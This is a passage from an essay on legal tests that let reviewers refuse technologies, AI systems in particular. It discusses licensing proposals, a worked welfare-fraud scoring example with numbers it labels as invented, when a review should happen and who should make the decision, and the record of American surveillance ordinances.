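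In 2008 the health authority in Bremen, Germany, refused to renew a permit for Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen who studied attention by recording from electrodes in the brains of macaque monkeys. The authority considered the animals' suffering ethically unjustifiable for basic research, a judgment German law already required it to make. Kreiter sued, and in 2012 the higher administrative court ruled in his favour because it accepted that the monkeys' distress was at most moderate and that the research was important. The federal court turned down a further appeal in 2014. Officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that a refusal on ethical grounds would be expensive to defend and might be overturned.

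The United States has tried a similar test for research that could create dangerous pathogens. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review of individual funding proposals. A proposal could pass only if reviewers found that the potential benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. Only a handful of projects were reviewed in the first five years, because a funding agency first had to decide that a project met the policy's definition of such research. The review did not cover privately funded work. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a pause on funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave the White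 House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer, and the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

### Where refusals come from

Strict wording predicts refusals poorly. The British "outweighs" sounds tougher than the Norwegian "meets a need", but the Norwegian clause kept out products that the British test would have approved. What a practice is compared with seems to matter more. Sentec's meter, Norway's combined antibiotics and the French school gates, which the regulator compared with badges, all failed partly because something else could do most of the job. In 1995, before the present regulations, British inspectors also rejected radioactive attachments to lightning conductors, which work without them. Such refusals are easy to explain and harm hardly anyone.

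Grassy Mountain is different because there was no ready substitute for that coal in that valley. The panel had expert evidence about a specific harm to a particular species, and it judged the benefits to be modest. Approval becomes routine when the benefit is large and vague, as with scientific knowledge, or when the government has already adopted it as policy, as with nuclear power. Almost any harm that regulators can keep within legal limits then looks small by comparison.

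This pattern appears in only a few cases from very different fields, and it may have other explanations. For example, Sentec was a small company with an untested product, while the nuclear industry has experienced advisers and political support.

### How to read a low refusal rate

A review that refuses almost nothing may be too lax to matter, or it may be so strict and well understood that people don't submit hopeless proposals. Suppose a hundred teams are planning projects, thirty of which would fail a fair review. If the reviewers are lax, all hundred teams apply and the reviewers might refuse two of the weak projects. If the reviewers are strict and everyone knows it, 28 of the weak teams might never apply, and the reviewers would refuse the other two. The refusal rate is under 3% in both cases, but the lax reviewers let 28 bad projects go ahead, while the strict reviewers let none through.

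The British radiation records show how wide the uncertainty can be. The Justification Application Centre's *Justification Register* (2012) lists ten decisions from before the 2004 regulations, and the only refusal was for lightning conductors. A later edition has 26 entries up to April 2024, but most are rulings on whether a practice was new, or applications that were withdrawn or still undecided. Only five are decisions on whether a practice was justified. The Rolls-Royce reactor brings the total to six, with one refusal, or about 17%. Applicants also withdrew three requests for a decision on justification, two of them for body scanners at the University of Bath. The register does not give their reasons, but if all three withdrew because they expected to lose, the test stopped four of nine proposals, or 44%.

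Guessing at those reasons would be a mistake. The company Newcleo scaled back its British operations while its application for a lead-cooled reactor was pending. Its chief executive blamed the government's refusal to make plutonium available and its support for other technologies, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo to scale back UK operations*. A minister called it a commercial decision, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reproduces. Neither mentioned the justification test, though someone guessing might have concluded that a strict test had deterred the company. The easiest improvement would be for review bodies to ask everyone who withdraws why, and to record enquiries that never become applications.

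Changes in the rules offer better evidence. If a test has been deterring the proposals it disfavours, their number should rise after its repeal, and rise faster than in similar countries whose rules stayed the same. For example, a researcher could count the near-copies of existing drugs that arrived in Norway after its need clause ended in 1994 and compare this with Sweden or Denmark. The researcher would have to separate the effect of ending the clause from the effects of other changes that came with EU medicines law, including easier access for foreign companies. Comparing countries at a single moment gives weaker but still useful evidence, because a company that sold a drug in Sweden but never submitted it in Norway may have expected Norway to refuse it.

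Deterrence can also be seen in the applications that people do submit. Reviewers could compare the first version of each application with the approved one to see whether applicants dropped the most harmful parts or only added safeguards and explanations. This would show whether the review did anything besides delay the project, though not whether the project was warranted.

The most direct check is to have a second panel, with no ties to the applicants and no knowledge of the first decisions, assess a random sample of approved projects. If it would have refused many of them, the low refusal rate probably reflects a weak test. If it agreed with nearly all the approvals, applicants are probably submitting few bad proposals. The panel would need different kinds of members from the original reviewers, or it might just repeat their assumptions. Animal research in the EU is well suited to this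 check because authorities must publish a plain-language summary of each project's expected benefits and harms. For experiments on primates and those involving severe suffering, they must also check afterwards whether the project achieved its objectives. If many approved projects caused the predicted harm but produced little of the predicted benefit, the test was probably not strict.

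## Writing the test for an AI review that can refuse

A legislature that wanted reviewers to be able to refuse an AI system would have to specify what the reviewers judge, what question they ask about it, what they compare it with, and who has the burden of proof. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed answers to each of these since at least 2011. The four choices interact, so a strict question, for example, achieves little if the applicant picks a weak alternative for comparison.

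### What the reviewers judge

The simplest unit of review is the model or algorithm itself. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them, much as the FDA approves medicines. Tutt chose to review the algorithm because the same one might some day both drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two transport regulators could then treat it differently. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a similar case for approving frontier models.

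This unit suits dangers that are present wherever a model is used, such as skill at hacking. It is a poor fit for deciding whether a system is warranted, because a general-purpose model has no purpose narrow enough to justify. Its developer can say that it helps people with written work, and nobody could name a substitute for all of that work. A reviewer would have to weigh millions of good uses against millions of bad ones, and could only permit or forbid them together.

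Tutt proposes to get around this with conditional approval. The agency might approve a driving algorithm only for cruise control on highways, and the law could punish "off-label" use, meaning any use outside that approval. This would be stricter than American drug rules, which let doctors prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never approved. It would also be hard to enforce for chatbots, because a caseworker can paste a benefit application into one and ask whether it looks honest without anyone else in the office knowing.

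Reviewing each use separately deals with the problem better. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describe research on people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Six months before those searches, their mouse movements showed tremors that only machine learning could detect. A licensing authority could let health care providers use this inference for early diagnosis and forbid it to firms that would use it to discriminate. The weakness of reviewing by use is that the applicant describes the use, and the same system might be described as "preventing benefit fraud" or as "choosing whose home to search."

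A review of each deployment can catch local problems that a general review would miss. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that helps judges decide whom to detain before trial, drew on data from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the tool's risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. But a review of each deployment leaves the practice itself unexamined, as in Amsterdam.

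*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) judges a whole class of practice, which it defines as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues compiled 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight closely, including tools for setting bail, screening job applicants and deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Because they chose those eight for their consequences, the pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the other 39 have the same flaws.

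The class needs a precise definition because lawyers will test it. Welfare-fraud scoring fits this definition awkwardly, because whether an application is false is a fact about the present, even though officials only learn it later, by investigating. Wang and colleagues use a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm as one of their illustrations, but a vendor could argue that its own product predicts nothing. Hand-written rules also fall outside the class because they involve no machine learning, although Wang and colleagues do not call everything outside it legitimate. A drafter could close both gaps by defining the class in terms of what officials do to people, such as "ranking applicants for public help by suspicion", without mentioning the technique.

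For welfare scoring, it is probably best to review the whole class of systems first and then the local conditions in each city that wants to use one. Reviewers could assess the dangers of a general-purpose model in a separate review, without trying to decide whether the model as a whole is worth having.

### What they ask

Reviewers might ask whether a system is safe enough, whether it works as claimed, whether anyone needs it, or whether it is better than the alternatives.

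A useless system can pass a test that measures only safety. Under one of Tutt's sample standards, the applicants a hiring algorithm favours must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Given enough applicants, a program that picked names at random would pass. Tutt offered this only as an illustration and would also have required proof that an algorithm was effective for its intended use.

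Many AI products fail the test of effectiveness. Epic, a large American health technology company, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A 2021 study measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Raji and colleagues (2022), whose work Chappidi and Singh summarise, classified the ways AI systems fail to function and argued that people should examine what a system can actually do. Some tasks, such as predicting criminality, may be hopeless from the start. More than 2,000 researchers asked academic journals to stop publishing studies that claimed to do this, including some that used people's faces.

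But a vendor can pass a test of effectiveness by claiming less, and a system can do exactly what its vendor claims without being worth having. Forecasts can also be right at first and wrong later. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk, expecting 15% fewer accidents among teenagers. Families then move to neighbourhoods that the model rates as lower risk, and teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks. The story is fiction, so it shows only how the gains could disappear. Still, a reviewer who looked at the forecast alone would have approved the model.

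Asking whether anybody needs a system comes closer to testing its warrant, but it gives reviewers wide discretion. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011) quotes a World Bank official who observed in 1996 that need is fairly clear for the starving but not for a family that already has two cars and three televisions. A reviewer who dislikes a consumer product can always find that nobody needs it. The test is safer for public bodies, which should be able to name a problem they have. Even then, it helps to ask who noticed the problem, since Chappidi and Singh report research showing that outside organisations put critical pressure on American agencies deciding whether to adopt AI.

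Baumer and Silberman wrote for designers of computer systems, and their three questions are still the clearest short test for not building something.

1. Could an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology? They discuss a proposal to put temperature sensors in gardens to work out where tomatoes would grow best. Gardeners could ask their neighbours.
2. Would the technology do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve? Churchgoers who saw a design for a handheld note-taking device thought that using it might disturb their "inner stillness".
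3. Does the technology solve a version of the problem that computers can handle, in place of the real one? A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car, but it does little to make anyone consider a bicycle.

The third question is the most useful for AI. "Which applicants look suspicious?" is a problem for a computer, but "Why do we pay people the wrong amount?" may not be. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that if you know it will rain, you know to take an umbrella, but few decisions about people follow so directly from a prediction. With a perfect fraud score, officials would know whom to investigate, but not whether investigating is the best way to stop wrong payments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) develops this point and treats such systems as interventions that change how an institution works, so accuracy is only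 part of what to evaluate.

Other tools help people discuss a proposed system before anyone builds it. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, use measurement theory to develop questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. The Situate AI Guidebook, which Kawakami and colleagues designed for public agencies, covers a proposal's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of its data and models, and how the agency would govern it. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) presents a toolkit for people with an early idea to compare its values and harms side by side.

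Copying one of these questions into a statute does not make it a legal test. A workshop question has no wrong answer, so the statute must also say which answer leads to refusal. The wording then matters more than its writers intended. Baumer and Silberman ask whether there is an *equally* viable alternative, and an applicant could pass that test by showing that its system was 1% better at ten times the price. Asking whether an alternative is "about as good, for less harm and money" would be vaguer but would identify more of the systems that should be refused.

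Some answers should be enough for refusal without any argument about values. Chappidi and Singh list reasons organisations abandon AI projects, including being unable to measure what they wanted to predict, lacking reliable records to check predictions against, and never defining success. An applicant with any of these problems cannot show that its system works, and reviewers could find that out in an afternoon.

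### What they compare it with

If reviewers compare an AI system with having no system, the baseline will usually be whatever the organisation does now. That process is easy to measure and often bad, so a mediocre system can beat it. The organisation can also benefit from neglecting its current process, since a worse process is easier to justify replacing with software.

An AI system is harder to justify when reviewers compare it with a non-AI remedy. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple numerical formulas, which a clerk can work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. But the organisation may never adopt the remedy. If reviewers refuse a fraud model because the city could hire twenty caseworkers, and the city then hires nobody, applicants are left with the old process. Reviewers should therefore count only remedies that the organisation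 could actually adopt, and say roughly what they would cost.

The last comparator is a repaired version of the same system. It avoids wasting good work when the fault is small. But almost any system has a conceivable repair, so this comparator can turn every refusal into a request for changes. Wang and colleagues argue that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws they describe. A drafter could allow one repair by a deadline and then require a decision.

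### Unlawful until justified

Malgieri and Pasquale have worked out the most complete proposal for putting the burden of proof on developers. Under their licensing system, it would be unlawful to sell or use a high-risk AI system until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. In an earlier version, the developer first assesses its own risks and certifies the result. If the risk is high, the developer must then ask a regulator, such as a data protection agency, for approval.

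The application would be a justification, which needs a norm and proof that the system satisfies it. They distinguish this from an explanation, which describes how a system reached a decision. They take most of their norms from Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires data processing to be lawful, fair, transparent and accurate, to keep to a stated purpose, and to use no more data than necessary. The provider would publish the justification, or a summary, so that people affected could challenge it. The regulator could charge fees and require audits and periodic renewal.

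Malgieri and Pasquale want review to happen before launch, partly because a late ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed some users who had grown attached to it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right but should never have had to choose between two harms.

The proposal's scope is not entirely settled. In most of the article, the presumption of unlawfulness covers high-risk systems, but at one point it requires all AI systems to be justified before commercialisation. The first round would cover only the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people. Amsterdam has fewer than a million inhabitants, so a tool the city builds for itself, like Smart Check, would not be covered in the first round.

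They answer three objections.

One objection is that licensing would crush small firms, which is why they propose size thresholds. But they recognise that a start-up scoring students could do serious harm, so they prefer lighter duties for small firms to a complete exemption. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same objection more strongly, since large companies can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups and university laboratories cannot. Size thresholds would relieve a small firm of this burden only until it grew past them.

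Another objection is that no suitable regulator exists. The bodies that set technical standards for the EU's AI Act do not understand civil rights well enough to judge them. Malgieri and Pasquale agree, but reply that these bodies would need money and authority, and that licensing may have to start in imperfect institutions. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warns that an FDA for AI could end in "check-box certification" and capture by the industry.

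The free expression objection is the most interesting, at least in the United States, where some lawyers regard processing information as speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare an AI licence to a parade permit, which a city can require to keep streets safe and orderly. They also cite an Illinois court that applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law restricting the facial recognition company Clearview AI, because the law did not favour any viewpoint. The parade comparison works for security and accuracy but not for warrant, because an American city may tell marchers which street to use but may not refuse a permit because it thinks their cause isn't worth marching for. A regulator that refused a chatbot as not worth having might face a similar challenge. One that refused a city's own fraud model would not, since the government can decline to use a tool without restricting anyone's speech.

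### Whether "appropriateness" covers warrant

Four of the five requirements concern how well a system is built. The other, appropriateness, might cover whether the system should exist, but Malgieri and Pasquale never define it.

They come nearest with an example. They think that building a specialised database of terrorists' faces may be reasonable, but that using facial recognition to ticket speeding drivers or find benefit fraud is "inappropriate, like using a sledgehammer to kill a fly". A rational government, they write, would refuse a licence for such purposes. So in their scheme, a working, accurate, unbiased system could be refused a licence because of its purpose.

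Still, the sledgehammer is an argument about whether the tool is proportionate, on the assumption that the fly should die. Most of the rest of the proposal also starts from the provider's declared purpose. The principles from Article 5 limit data to what that purpose requires, and accuracy means being fit for it. The provider must show that its purpose is not illegitimate, but a pointless purpose can be legitimate. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the grounds for denying a licence need more work.

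An appropriateness test therefore allows reviewers to ask whether a system is warranted but doesn't require them to, and a cautious regulator would probably read the test narrowly. A legislature that wanted to require the question could define a system as appropriate only if it addresses a real problem, stated without mentioning the system, and no other available measure would address that problem about as well with less harm. This definition would go further than radiation law by requiring a search for alternatives.

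Tutt's proposal does not go that far. Under the FDA's "safe and effective" standard, a fourth drug that works as well as three existing ones is entitled to approval. But Tutt agrees with Malgieri and Pasquale on the burden of proof. So do Wang and colleagues, who would require developers to give satisfactory answers about the seven flaws before going ahead. Their 2023 draft calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 published version makes the milder claim that it fails on its own terms.

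How much proof to require can matter as much as who must provide it. In Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars, the company must show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate, a company whose cars had none would need about 265 million miles of testing to meet that standard. A careful company might never reach that mileage without first putting cars on the road. The FDA reduces this problem by making developers prove safety and efficacy at a series of "approval gates", as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes. Developers can then use early evidence to get permission for a larger trial.

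The applicant also should not have to disprove every alternative someone can think of. A fair rule might require the applicant to prove its claims about its own system, and let anyone propose an alternative by giving a plausible account of how it would work and what it would cost. The applicant would then have to answer the serious proposals, by trying them if necessary.

### Scoring welfare applications, with invented numbers

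Every figure in this example is invented. A city receives 10,000 applications for benefits a year, and 500 of them would lead to a wrong payment. Of those, 200 are fraudulent and 300 contain honest mistakes. A wrong payment costs the city €8,000. An investigation costs €300 in staff time. Investigating someone whose application was correct also causes worry, intrusion and delay, which the reviewers value at €500.

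Caseworkers now investigate 1,000 applications. They find 200 of the 500 wrong ones, missing 60%, and investigate 800 of the 9,500 correct ones, or 8.4%. The city wants to replace their judgment with software that would also choose 1,000 applications but find 300 wrong ones. It would miss 40% of the wrong applications and select 7.4% of the correct ones for investigation. Running, testing and supervising it would cost €360,000 a year.

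The reviewers compare the two by taking the wrong payments each prevents and subtracting the cost of investigations, the harm to correct applicants and the cost of any change. The result is €1,600,000 − €300,000 − €400,000 = €900,000 for the caseworkers and €2,400,000 − €300,000 − €350,000 − €360,000 = €1,390,000 for the software. The software's net benefit is €490,000 higher, and it also bothers fewer innocent people, so it easily passes a test that compares it only with the present process.

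Somebody then reads the application form and finds that most of the honest mistakes come from one confusing question about a partner's income. A clearer form, with a phone call to anyone who leaves that question blank, would cost €80,000 a year and prevent 250 of the 300 mistakes. Caseworkers could then investigate only the 400 most suspicious applications, and would find 80 of the 250 remaining wrong applications.

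| Option (all figures invented) | Wrong payments prevented | Correct applicants investigated | Yearly cost of the change | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers choose, as now | 200 | 800 | none | €900,000 |
| Software chooses | 300 | 700 | €360,000 | €1,390,000 |
| New form, caseworkers choose | 330 | 320 | €80,000 | €2,280,000 |
| New form, software chooses | 370 | 280 | €440,000 | €2,260,000 |

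The software's net benefit is €890,000 lower than the new form's. The vendor will reasonably reply that the city could adopt both. If the reviewers compared both together with the present process, the package would pass with a net gain of €1,360,000, but the form alone would gain €1,380,000. Adding the software to the form brings €340,000 of benefit at a cost of €360,000. British officials reasoned the same way about the radioactive gas meter.

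The result depends heavily on how the city states its purpose. Suppose investigators find fraud and honest mistakes in proportion to how common they are. The software alone would then catch 120 people committing fraud, compared with 80 for the present caseworkers and 64 for caseworkers with the new form. The software therefore ranks first and the new form last if the purpose is to catch fraud, but the new form does clearly better than the software if the purpose is to stop wrong payments. A city that wanted the software could get that result just by stating its purpose as catching fraud.

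Who bears the burden of proof also matters, because nobody has tried the form. If objectors must prove that it would prevent 250 mistakes, they will fail and the city will buy the software. The city could test the form for a few months at a fraction of the software's price if it had to answer the objectors instead. Even if the form fell short of its supporters' hopes, preventing only 140 mistakes and leaving caseworkers to find 80 wrong applications afterwards, it would still do slightly better than the software alone.

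### What the numbers cannot settle

With the new form in place, the net benefit is only €20,000 lower with the software than with caseworkers choosing, and that gap depends on valuing the harm of a wrongful investigation at €500, which nobody measured. One city councillor, who has talked to people whose payments stopped while officials went through their bank records, thinks €1,500 is closer. At that value, the new form's net benefit falls to €1,960,000 with caseworkers choosing and €1,980,000 with the software. The software comes out ahead because it spares 40 more correct applicants an investigation, so the councillor's concern for innocent people is a reason to vote for it.

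A second councillor accepts all these figures, including the €1,500, and votes against. This councillor thinks a city should not make people submit to a suspicion score in order to ask for help. The objection applies to all 10,000 applicants, including those nobody investigates, and a more accurate model would not remove it. The Participation Council in Amsterdam held a broadly similar view of Smart Check.

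The reviewers could try to include this objection by putting a price on being scored. A price of €2 per applicant would exactly cancel the software's €20,000 advantage. But the reviewers couldn't work out from the caseload or the error rates whether €2 is too high or too low, and the second councillor would say that no amount of money can make up for a loss of the applicants' standing as citizens. The first councillor could fairly answer that caseworkers also judge applicants by suspicion, but less consistently and without writing it down.

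The sum already contains a judgment of this kind. Subtracting the harm to claimants from the city's €8,000 in savings assumes that a public gain can make up for an injury to people who receive none of it. Many people accept that for taxes and roads, but some of them would not accept it here.

Reviewers can at least record such a disagreement. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers facing a new AI system, recommends keeping a log of arguments, judgments and counter-judgments. Here, the log would record that the councillors agreed about the error rates but disagreed about whether to score people who need help, so nobody would waste time improving the model to persuade the second councillor.

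Even with a log, the drafter has to say whether an objection like the second councillor's can be enough by itself to justify refusal. If only measurable harms count, the objection has no weight, however many people share it. If it is enough, the reviewers could have refused before anyone counted the wrong payments, and the applicant would be entitled to ask who gave them that authority.

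## When the review happens, who decides and whether a refusal lasts

A test for refusing AI systems needs somebody to apply it, preferably while refusing is still practical. Organisations already stop AI systems without such a test, but in the cases on record they mostly did so late, and often because outsiders pressed them to.

Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of them (85%), the system was already in use. About 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments.

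A database of incidents makes abandonment look later than it is, because systems that are never launched rarely cause incidents. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 respondents described 12 abandoned systems, only one of which was abandoned at the deployment stage. They also described five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. Of these 17 cases, 14 involved problems in development, such as data that nobody could label reliably, and only three involved ethical concerns. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead.

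The survey recruited its respondents through professional networks and is far too small to show how common any of this is. Still, the two samples together suggest that organisations quietly drop projects they can't get to work, while people mostly raise ethical objections after launch, when outsiders can see the system.

Government systems show a similar pattern. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Only three ended during development and nine after a pilot, while 31 ended after officials had put them to use. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society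 to 26, and legal action to 19. This sample also favours late and public failures, because the cases came from asking experts and searching published documents.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms. In 24 of them, at least one organisation had given up the system. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general. In a typical campaign, people find out about a system or the harm it does, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the owner, who may then decide to wind the system down.

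The first step can take a long time. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public knew. Going to court is slow too. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care. By contrast, Oregon stopped a four-year pilot of a tool for screening child abuse reports two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it. Relying on journalists to notice the right system is better than having no review, but it is haphazard.

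### Too early to know, too late to stop

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma that applies to any review. People can easily change course while a technology is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be, and by the time they do, changing course is expensive.

Money already spent can change the right decision. Suppose a city plans to spend €2 million on a system that will bring benefits worth €1 million. A reviewer who sees the plan before any money is spent should refuse it. But if the reviewer first sees it after the city has spent €1.7 million, finishing will cost €300,000 and still bring €1 million, so the right decision is to finish, even though the project was never worth starting. This is not the sunk cost fallacy, because the reviewer compares the benefits only with the money still to be spent. A department that understands this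 has a reason to start early and delay the review until much of the money is spent.

The harm a late ban does to users is harder to dismiss than lost money. Malgieri and Pasquale cite the distress of Replika's users after Italy blocked the companion chatbot in 2023. Their evidence is a little muddled, since one of the articles they cite is about users whose companions had suddenly begun to reject them sexually. The company had changed its product, and the change affected people well beyond Italy. Still, a ban and a forced redesign both take something from people who have come to rely on the product. A reviewer who looked at Replika before its launch could hardly have predicted how attached people would become, but nobody would have lost a companion if the reviewer had refused it then.

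The alternative can also disappear. America's National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff shortly before users reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. It withdrew the chatbot, but the staff who could have taken over were already gone. When courts struck down algorithms that decided how much home care disabled people received, officials had to find another method quickly. The no-action option gets worse the longer an organisation uses a system, so a late reviewer who compares the two will be more inclined to keep the system, even if it hasn't improved.

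All this favours reviewing the idea before anyone builds or buys anything. Reviewers can judge an objection that does not depend on performance, such as the belief that a city should not score people who ask for help, as easily then as later. They can also learn about a system's likely effects at this stage. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who announced their plans before launch sometimes dropped them before anyone was harmed.

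At the point of purchase, reviewers can examine a real product, but they may depend on the vendor for information. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found that fewer than half of the local surveillance laws addressed the secrecy agreements that vendors often demand, and only three banned such agreements.

A pilot provides much better evidence. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to evaluate its trial of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, and their findings helped persuade the state not to continue. The danger is that a pilot never ends. Oregon's had lasted four years, which is long enough for staff to forget how they worked before. Every pilot should have an end date after which the system is switched off unless somebody approves its continued use.

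Release is the natural time to review consumer products because a company sells them to everyone at once. Mistakes at this stage are somewhat easier to correct, since Johnson and colleagues found that owners abandoned consumer products and stand-alone chatbots faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. But this depends on the product, as Replika shows.

A review at renewal, when a contract or approval expires, can draw on years of records. The organisation is also deciding whether to spend new money, so the money already spent matters less. But renewal is also when the most people depend on the system, and when a department is most likely to treat approval as a formality.

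Reviewers should ask different questions at each stage, because more facts become available as a project proceeds. At the idea stage they can consider objections of principle and obvious alternatives, at the end of the pilot they can assess performance, and at renewal they can ask whether anyone still needs the system. A project that passes the first review has permission only to gather evidence.

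### Choosing the decision-maker

The body that decides should have the standing to settle disputes about values, know enough to understand the system, and have no stake in the answer.

| Decision-maker | Legitimacy | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong, since voters can remove its members | Can hire experts but has little time for single systems | Open to lobbying and party pressure |
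| Regulator | Comes from the law that created it | Usually the best | Good if politicians cannot easily cut its budget, though it may grow close to the industry |
| Elected city council | Strong for the city's own systems | Weak without expert staff | Often relies on the department that wants the system |
| Company board | None outside the company | Knows the product well | Weak, because it answers to the owners |
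| Citizens' panel | Some, if the organisers choose members by lot | Depends on the briefing | Strong, unless the organisers steer it |

A regulator is the best choice when the dispute is about facts, such as whether a tool detects sepsis. It is a poor choice for deciding whether people should have to submit to a suspicion score. Wolpe's objection to letting appointed experts settle ultimate ends is strongest for questions like that. A legislature can settle them for a whole class of systems, and a city council can settle them for the systems the city uses.

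Citizens' panels are more capable than their critics suppose. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 ordinary members were chosen at random, spent several weekends on abortion and recommended allowing it. The recommendation was advisory, and voters, who had the democratic mandate to decide, agreed in a referendum the next year. An elected council advised by a capable panel would be a similar arrangement for AI, and some American cities already have one.

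### Ten years of surveillance ordinances

In June 2016, Santa Clara County, California, passed the first American law requiring elected officials to approve police surveillance technology. By January 2022, six other places in California and fifteen elsewhere had passed similar laws, according to Secure Justice's *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022). The ACLU's model ordinance (2024) covers "if and how" a city should fund, buy or use such technology, so it explicitly raises the question of whether the technology is warranted.

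The digital rights group EFF describes the usual procedure. A department publishes a report on the technology's likely impact and a proposed policy for using it, and the public can comment on them. The department may not acquire or use the technology until the council agrees. City of Oakland (2017), a draft of that city's law, allows the council to approve a technology only after determining that its benefits outweigh the costs and concerns. San Francisco's law has a similar test. As written, these ordinances have almost everything that Amsterdam's review of Smart Check lacked: a review before the technology is acquired, a test that covers benefits, and elected officials who can refuse.

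Refusals have been very rare. Secure Justice counted one permanent rejection in the seven Californian jurisdictions up to January 2022, and no order to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology and the other six places had about ten policies each, so the rejection rate was very roughly one in 190, or about half of one per cent. Secure Justice campaigns for these laws and was trying to persuade Portland, Oregon, to pass one, so it had a reason to make them sound harmless, but it would have had little reason to hide refusals that were on the public record.

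The count leaves out the bans that San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley had placed on their own use of facial recognition before any department proposed it. It also leaves out the proposals that changed during review. Councils sent several back, and most of the others were changed. An Oakland transport manager said the process had made staff and vendors address things they might have overlooked. These benefits of review are real, but they concern how a city uses a technology. The police chief of Davis thought the real goal was "to disclose what we do have", and reported that the council had approved most of his requests.

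Some of the laws had little effect at first. Fidler found that seven of the 14 places were actively overseeing surveillance in 2020 and four were not. The inactive ones were mostly small, and their police may not have tried to buy anything.

San Francisco has the most thorough public record. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) reports that the city had approved policies for 53 technologies by August 2024. Another 31 that were in use when the law passed in 2019 still had none, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The law lets departments keep using such technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approves or rejects a policy for it, so a department loses nothing by being slow to submit one.

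Exemptions have since weakened the law further. The district attorney and the sheriff have together exempted 48 technologies by certifying that compliance would obstruct their work. In March 2024 San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police try a new technology for a year without a policy and then continue until the board decides. EFF (2024) complains that this "gutted" the ordinance. The measure did shift the burden to the board, which must now act to stop a technology that officers already use. But voters chose it, and anyone who wants elected bodies to make these decisions has to accept that voters may loosen the rules.

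The auditors complained that a device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. San Jose, by contrast, sorts proposals by risk and sends only the riskiest to its council. That seems much better, because councillors who have to approve dozens of harmless gadgets will get used to approving things.

The voting rule can also decide the outcome. In October 2026 the Los Angeles city council voted 9 to 6 to veto a police pilot of licence plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles. A veto needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). The same votes would have stopped the pilot if it had needed a majority in favour. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council does have to give its approval. The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves Surveillance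 Technologies Despite Resident Pushback* describes a narrow vote there for two police technologies and a postponed vote on drones.

### San Diego says no twice

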